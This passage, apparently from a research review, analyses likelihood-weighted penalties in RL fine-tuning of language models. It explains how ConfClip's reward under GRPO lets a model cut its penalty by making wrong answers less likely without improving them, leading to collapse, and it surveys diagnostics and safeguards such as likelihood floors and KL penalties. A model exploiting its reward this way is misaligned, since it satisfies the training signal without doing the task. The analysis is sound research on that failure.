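A model can reduce a likelihood-weighted penalty without improving its answers, by making all its wrong answers less likely. ConfClip shows this happening. Its basic reward for a right answer is the answer's normalised likelihood, and for a wrong answer it is the negative of that answer's normalised likelihood. This is meant to reward confident right answers most and penalise confident errors most.

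GRPO can reinforce a wrong answer when it turns these rewards into advantages. Suppose four rollouts are all wrong, three with a normalised likelihood of 0.9 and one with 0.3. The rewards are −0.9, −0.9, −0.9 and −0.3. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are −0.58 for the three more likely answers and +1.73 for the less likely one. GRPO would give the same +1.73 to the only right answer in a group of four. The advantages would not change if the last likelihood were 0.89, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap.

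Zhang and colleagues tested this reward with GSPO. After a few steps, the model produced only wrong answers, and its final confidence was several orders of magnitude lower than with ordinary GSPO. They argue that the model gives many wrong answers and few right ones to hard questions, so reinforcement of wrong answers it gave low likelihood can outweigh reinforcement of right answers.

The remedy sets a minimum of 0.8 on the likelihood used in the reward. Rewards for wrong answers then stay between −1 and −0.8, so a model gains nothing by lowering an error's likelihood below 0.8. With this limit, training was stable and confidence stayed close to GSPO's. In separate tests with GRPO on MATH, the limited version scored 64.3% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 72.4% with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 63.1% and 71.5% for plain GRPO.

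LENS also favours low-likelihood wrong answers in negative groups, but its updates there are much smaller, which probably explains why Feng and colleagues saw no collapse.

#### Telling the two apart

A slower fall in entropy is not enough to show that a method preserves useful variety, because random text has high entropy too. *Rewards as Labels* reports that GRPO's entropy collapsed and DAPO's exploded in the same experiment, and that both did poorly on validation problems. Researchers would need to plot entropy alongside accuracy throughout training:

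- If the model is exploring usefully, entropy stays up while Pass@1 holds or rises and Pass@k rises.
- If it is only becoming less predictable, entropy rises while Pass@1 falls, and Pass@k eventually falls too.

Tracking the model's likelihoods for a fixed set of right and wrong solutions would make the diagnosis clearer. Useful training should lower the likelihood of the wrong solutions more than that of the right ones. If both fall equally, the model has only become more random. Another check is to sample from a GRPO-trained model at a higher temperature. If this matches the weighted method's entropy and Pass@k without losing more accuracy, the weighting has no benefit beyond what raising the temperature provides.

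The published ACE results don't settle the question, because the entropy measurements cover only the first 20 steps. At the default strength, Pass@1 and Pass@32 both rose, which is evidence against mere randomness. At α = 5, Pass@32 was still higher than GRPO's but Pass@1 was lower, as one would expect if stronger penalties increased variety but reduced accuracy. The differences are small, though, and the paper gives no entropy for that setting.

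### Safeguards and their costs

Most safeguards make the weighted penalty more uniform, so they tend to reduce the intended effect along with the risk.

| Safeguard | Examples | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on large weights | The floor under D in LENS, the 1/τ limit in *Rewards as Labels* | Very confident errors get little more than moderately confident ones |
| A minimum on small weights | The 0.8 limit in ConfClip | All errors below the limit get the same penalty |
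| Small coefficients | 0.25 for negative groups in LENS, 0.0001 for the unlikelihood loss in OXA | The penalty may become too weak to matter |
| Length normalisation | LENS, ACE, ConfClip | Padding still raises the weight, and ACE's weights become almost equal |

LENS and ACE also detach the weight, so that training treats it as a fixed number. Detaching doesn't prevent the failure in ConfClip, because ConfClip changes only the rewards, and GRPO-style algorithms already treat rewards as fixed. The model still became less predictable, because training reinforced the unlikely errors it sampled.

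A KL penalty can help more. When Pei and colleagues removed theirs, the model drifted from the reference and training collapsed at around step 120, even though their loss had a bounded weight. Other methods seem not to need one. Adding a KL penalty made no significant difference in *Rewards as Labels*, and LENS trained stably without one. This is probably because both methods also reward right answers, whereas Pei and colleagues' method only penalises wrong ones, so without a KL penalty nothing keeps the model close to the reference.
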